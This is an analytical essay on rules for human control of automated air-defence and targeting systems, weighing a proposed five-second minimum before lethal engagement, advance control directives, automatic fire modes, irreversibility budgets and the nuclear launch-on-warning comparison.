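*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation in April 2026, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission needed it, subject to notifying Congress, and the services could set longer intervals where a strike was hard to reverse or civilians were nearby. The rule would not apply to systems that stop incoming munitions, such as those that protect tanks from rockets, because they do not have time to wait.

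The best argument for a minimum is that below some interval a person can't do anything useful. Better training and clearer displays will not help someone who has no time to look at the screen. A legal minimum would also require someone to justify giving the person less than five seconds, whereas at present a commander may have to justify letting a person slow the system down.

The group derives its number from three kinds of evidence. The first comes from drivers who take back control from an automated car. The group reports that drivers with less than about three seconds can't form even a minimal picture of what is around them, and that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, which makes five the midpoint. In the study it cites, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed people short animated clips of traffic and asked them to reconstruct the scene. Their accuracy in placing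 the cars levelled off at 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of speed were still improving at 20. Speed is one of the things an air-defence crew most needs to check, so five seconds may be too short even by this evidence.

The group takes its upper limit from Canadian research by Bryant and Smith (2011) on identifying friend and foe. People identified targets less well when position updates arrived about ten seconds late. The group concludes that waiting much longer than five seconds begins to do harm. This doesn't follow, because late updates mean people are looking at old information. A crew that waits ten seconds in front of a working radar has newer information at the end than at the start.

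The remaining evidence is the shootdown of the Tornado, which the group says was hit less than ten seconds after detection. A better-supported figure for the time available to decide is about a minute, already twelve times the proposed minimum of five seconds. The group itself says the case doesn't prove that a five-second minimum would have prevented the shootdown.

A more serious difficulty is the exemption for incoming munitions. Whether it applies depends on what the crew or the computer thinks the target is, and in several of the earlier cases that was the mistake:

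| Case | What the crew or system took the target for | Would the five-second rule apply? | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | An F-14 fighter | Yes | 3 min 40 s |
| Tornado | An anti-radiation missile | Probably not | About 1 min |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile | Probably not | Seconds |
| Flight 752 | An aircraft or missile heading for Tehran | Unclear | Less than 5 min |
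| Gettysburg, two jets | Cruise missiles | Probably not | Unclear |

Five more seconds might have mattered most in the F/A-18 case, since nobody had checked the target's speed. But the system had labelled the track a ballistic missile, so the shot would have been exempt. Congress could fix this by basing the exemption on the time available instead of the target's label. The crew would then get its five seconds even against a supposed missile, provided the latest firing time was more than five seconds away.

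The group also says that a minimum would not be entirely new, because Aegis and Patriot already give supervisors a few seconds. It describes these periods as "in the low single-digit seconds", which suggests that some are shorter than five seconds. The rule would therefore either change how those systems work or exempt them, and if it exempted them it would have little effect on air defence.

Lawmakers would also have to specify what happens when the five seconds are over. The group intends the rule to make human approval the normal case, but a rule that required only an interval would permit a system to wait five seconds and then fire with nobody at the console. In the airfield example, a machine that recommended firing at 35 seconds could fire at 40, though the crew could have waited until 185. A minimum interval protects against the shortest decisions but does not specify how a crew should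 use the minutes it often has.

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons as saying that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises "little, if any, judgment". The delegation was arguing against a requirement for direct human control, and added that automation can carry out human judgement. Its point also applies to a minimum interval, since an operator can press a button as reflexively after five seconds as after one. But five seconds at least gives the operator time to look if they choose to, which half a second does not.

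The group admits that a five-second rule would be a disadvantage against an enemy whose systems fire at machine speed. But a battery that has prepared the shot often loses nothing by waiting, because the five seconds can pass while the target is still coming into range.

### Orders written before the fight

People could think through the decision to fire in advance, when they have more time than in the last seconds. *The Hour That Worked* (2026), a guest commentary by Burak Oktenli for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues for this by comparing two American air campaigns against Iran. In June 2025 US bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on two nuclear sites in about 25 minutes. Planners had chosen the targets, the weapons and the number of bombs long before, so the pilots carried out decisions others had made without time pressure.

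The campaign that began in February 2026 used AI to speed up targeting and hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. That day, an American cruise missile struck a school in Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. Preliminary findings suggest the targeting data were about nine years old, from when the building was part of a military compound. Oktenli argues that compressing targeting into seconds removed the point when someone would have checked the data.

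Oktenli accepts that a few well-studied sites are easier to strike correctly than a thousand new ones, and that most combat can't follow a script. Oktenli therefore ends with a narrower demand, that every operation have a point, open to later inspection, at which a person exercised authority and confirmed that the data were still valid. The comparison covers only two campaigns, which differed in many ways, so it can't show that speed caused the error. Old data have misled slower operations too.

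The Minab strike also weakens the case for deciding early. Someone had once correctly identified the building as military, but no one checked again before the attack. Oktenli's concern about allied operations weakens it too. NATO members can refuse to take part in a strike that breaks their national rules, but only if their representative has time to see the target and object. Both examples support combining early planning with a late check.

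A further problem in air defence is that nobody can identify a radar track before it appears, but commanders can set in advance the rule for dealing with it. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a formal document for this, called an advance control directive. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would sign the directive before a system went into action and would remain responsible for what the system did under it.

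Devitt puts most of the weight on how people prepare the document. The commander would work with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts, and would watch the system handle many invented situations. Designers would slow down the simulation of a fast system until a person could follow each decision. The finished directive would describe, among other things:

- what the system can do and where it is vulnerable
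- the conditions and missions for which the commander has authorised it
- the commander's goals and the risks the commander will accept
- who is responsible for which of its actions
- the records it must keep for later review

US weapons control statuses and rules of engagement already resemble an advance directive, but a directive would add detail, a named person and a record of what that person knew. Devitt holds that a commander who receives only part of the relevant information can't be fully responsible for the result. The use of Patriot in 2003 would not have met this condition for full responsibility, because the Army had not taught crews that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, even though tests had shown it. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests an earlier remedy, a certificate for each AI system that lists its known failures and the uses it is not fit for.

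Devitt also reports the best evidence against the idea. Advance care directives have been in use for more than 40 years, and many studies have found that they made no difference to the outcomes that matter. A patient's condition changes quickly, and the document rarely fits the situation that arises. Devitt advises anyone planning to use autonomous weapons to take these findings seriously. The reply is that a machine, unlike a patient, can be limited to a few functions and will not revise its instructions. The second property makes the machine predictable, but also means it will carry out an order its commander would have withdrawn on seeing the track.

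An advance order can require a late decision, which removes part of the conflict between the two approaches. A directive for the battery at the airfield might allow automatic fire only at tracks that move like ballistic missiles. For anything slower, it might require a call to air traffic control and a person's consent. The battery would then hold its shot until the latest firing time, or until waiting a few more seconds would lose a second shot that the commander had judged more valuable than another check. The commander would already have weighed the two kinds of error calmly, so the crew would only have to judge the evidence. The rule would still allow automatic fire at a false track that moved like a ballistic missile, so the battery would also need a way to detect interference.

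### Letting the machine fire at once

Even critics of automatic fire accept that people can't handle some attacks manually. Hawley, who criticised Patriot's automatic mode, conceded this about ballistic missiles, and the National Research Council thought that boost-phase defence would need advance authority to fire.

Many targets at once can overwhelm a crew, just as fast ones can. Work writes that Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes to deal with large raids "that would overwhelm human operators". Suppose 30 drones approach the airfield and one person spends five seconds reviewing each. The reviews alone take 150 seconds, which is the whole period in which the battery in the example can fire. A crew that judged every track would run out of time and let some of the drones through.

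Work also argues that better automation will reduce mistaken attacks. He cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused, and people made most of those errors. He thinks that software that combined the data better might have saved Iran Air flight 655. This is plausible, since the ship's computer had the airliner's altitude right when the crew had it wrong. But it supports letting the machine help identify the target, not letting it fire as well, and in 2003 the wrong identifications came from Patriot's own software.

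Firing at once is risky because a fast attack and a false alarm can look the same. Coalition aircraft flew thousands of sorties in 2003 for each missile that Patriot engaged, so automatic fire had many chances to hit friendly aircraft. During a real raid, with friendly aircraft kept away, missiles outnumber them, and delaying fire on each track does more harm than good. The case for automatic fire therefore depends on confining it to such periods and on someone noticing when they end. According to Work, both Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control, which he considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. On 2 April 2003, however, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready either did not know or had forgotten that his order would make the system fire. An automatic mode that switched off after a few minutes unless a commander renewed it would depend less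 on memory.

Identification and firing can also be split between a person and a machine. *Give Fighter Aircraft Automatic Gun Engagement Software To Shoot Down Drones* (Rogoway, 2026) proposes that a fighter's computer fly the aircraft and fire its gun at slow attack drones, which are small and dangerous to approach. The computer would take over this precise work after the sensors had locked onto a target. The pilot would choose the attack and could break it off at any time. This split is easier to arrange against a slow drone than against a missile, because there is usually time to identify the drone first.

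### A budget for irreversible acts

Most of these proposals treat each shot separately. In *The Controllability Trap*, Sahoo (2026) instead proposes a limit on the total irreversible action a military AI agent may take before a person has to check again. Each action gets a score from 0 to 1 based on how hard it is to undo. When the sum of the scores reaches a budget set by the commander, the system pauses until a person authorises it to continue. The system must also show the commander its plan in advance, including how much of the budget the plan would use.

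Sahoo is concerned about many small, individually authorised steps that together produce an outcome nobody can reverse. The framework also restricts a system to reversible actions when other signs suggest that its operators are losing control of it. This restriction matches the idea of preparing a shot while withholding the launch.

A running total is poorly suited to controlling individual interceptor launches. One launch can kill everyone on an airliner, so a budget that allows several launches before a pause doesn't protect the first aircraft. To protect it, a commander would have to set the budget below the score of one launch, which amounts to requiring consent for every shot. The method is more useful as an additional check on automatic mode during a raid. If a battery had to stop for fresh authorisation after, say, four launches, a fault that filled the screen with false missiles could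 not empty its launchers. In a real raid, the same pause would interrupt the defence, so the commander would want to renew the budget before it ran out.

Someone also has to choose the scores, and an action's score depends on the circumstances. Switching on a radar is easy to reverse in peacetime, but in a war it may permanently reveal a battery's position. Sahoo illustrates the framework with an invented surveillance mission by eight drones, and nobody has tested the framework on a weapon.

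### When preparation looks like an attack

Early preparation may do harm even if the crew then stands down, although the proposal for it assumes otherwise. A pilot whose warning receiver reports a fire-control radar can't tell whether the crew on the ground intends to fire or is only getting ready, and may attack in response. In 2003 an American F-16 pilot who believed that a Patriot radar had targeted him fired on the battery.

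Navies treat aiming weapons or fire-control radars at other ships and aircraft as dangerous even in peacetime. The non-binding Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which the naval chiefs of more than 20 Pacific countries adopted in 2014, advises commanders against it. In December 2018 Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of directing its fire-control radar at a Japanese patrol aircraft. South Korea denied it. Neither side fired, but the dispute damaged relations between the two militaries for years.

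The objection applies only to preparation that others can detect. An opponent can't see a computer assign a battery to a track or calculate an intercept, but any aircraft with a receiver can easily detect a radar lock, and satellites or drones may spot crews raising launchers. A battery can do the hidden work at any time beforehand and leave the detectable steps until they are needed. In the airfield example, if locking on takes 10 seconds, the crew can wait until 175 seconds to do it and still fire at 185.

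Locking on late gives the crew less time to notice a friendly pilot's protest or an enemy turning away, so the right moment depends on the situation. In a war already under way, an enemy learns little new from a radar lock, and the chance of a friendly protest may justify locking on early, but in a crisis between countries still at peace, the lock itself could start the fighting.

### The nuclear comparison

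The best-known argument for delaying a launch concerns nuclear missiles. Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its land-based missiles when its sensors report an attack, before the incoming warheads can destroy them. Its leaders may have only minutes to decide, and they cannot recall the missiles. In November 1979, a training exercise fed into American warning computers looked like a large Soviet attack, and officers found the error by checking other sensors. William Perry, a former US secretary of defense, has argued for giving up launch on warning, largely because missiles on submarines would survive an attack and could retaliate later. Defenders of the policy reply that a country that waits could lose its land-based missiles, and that an enemy who expected this might be more tempted to strike. The case for delay is stronger here than in air defence, because a country with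 submarines can still respond after the first warheads land. An air-defence crew has to intercept a weapon before it lands, so the nuclear argument supports waiting only until the crew's latest firing time.
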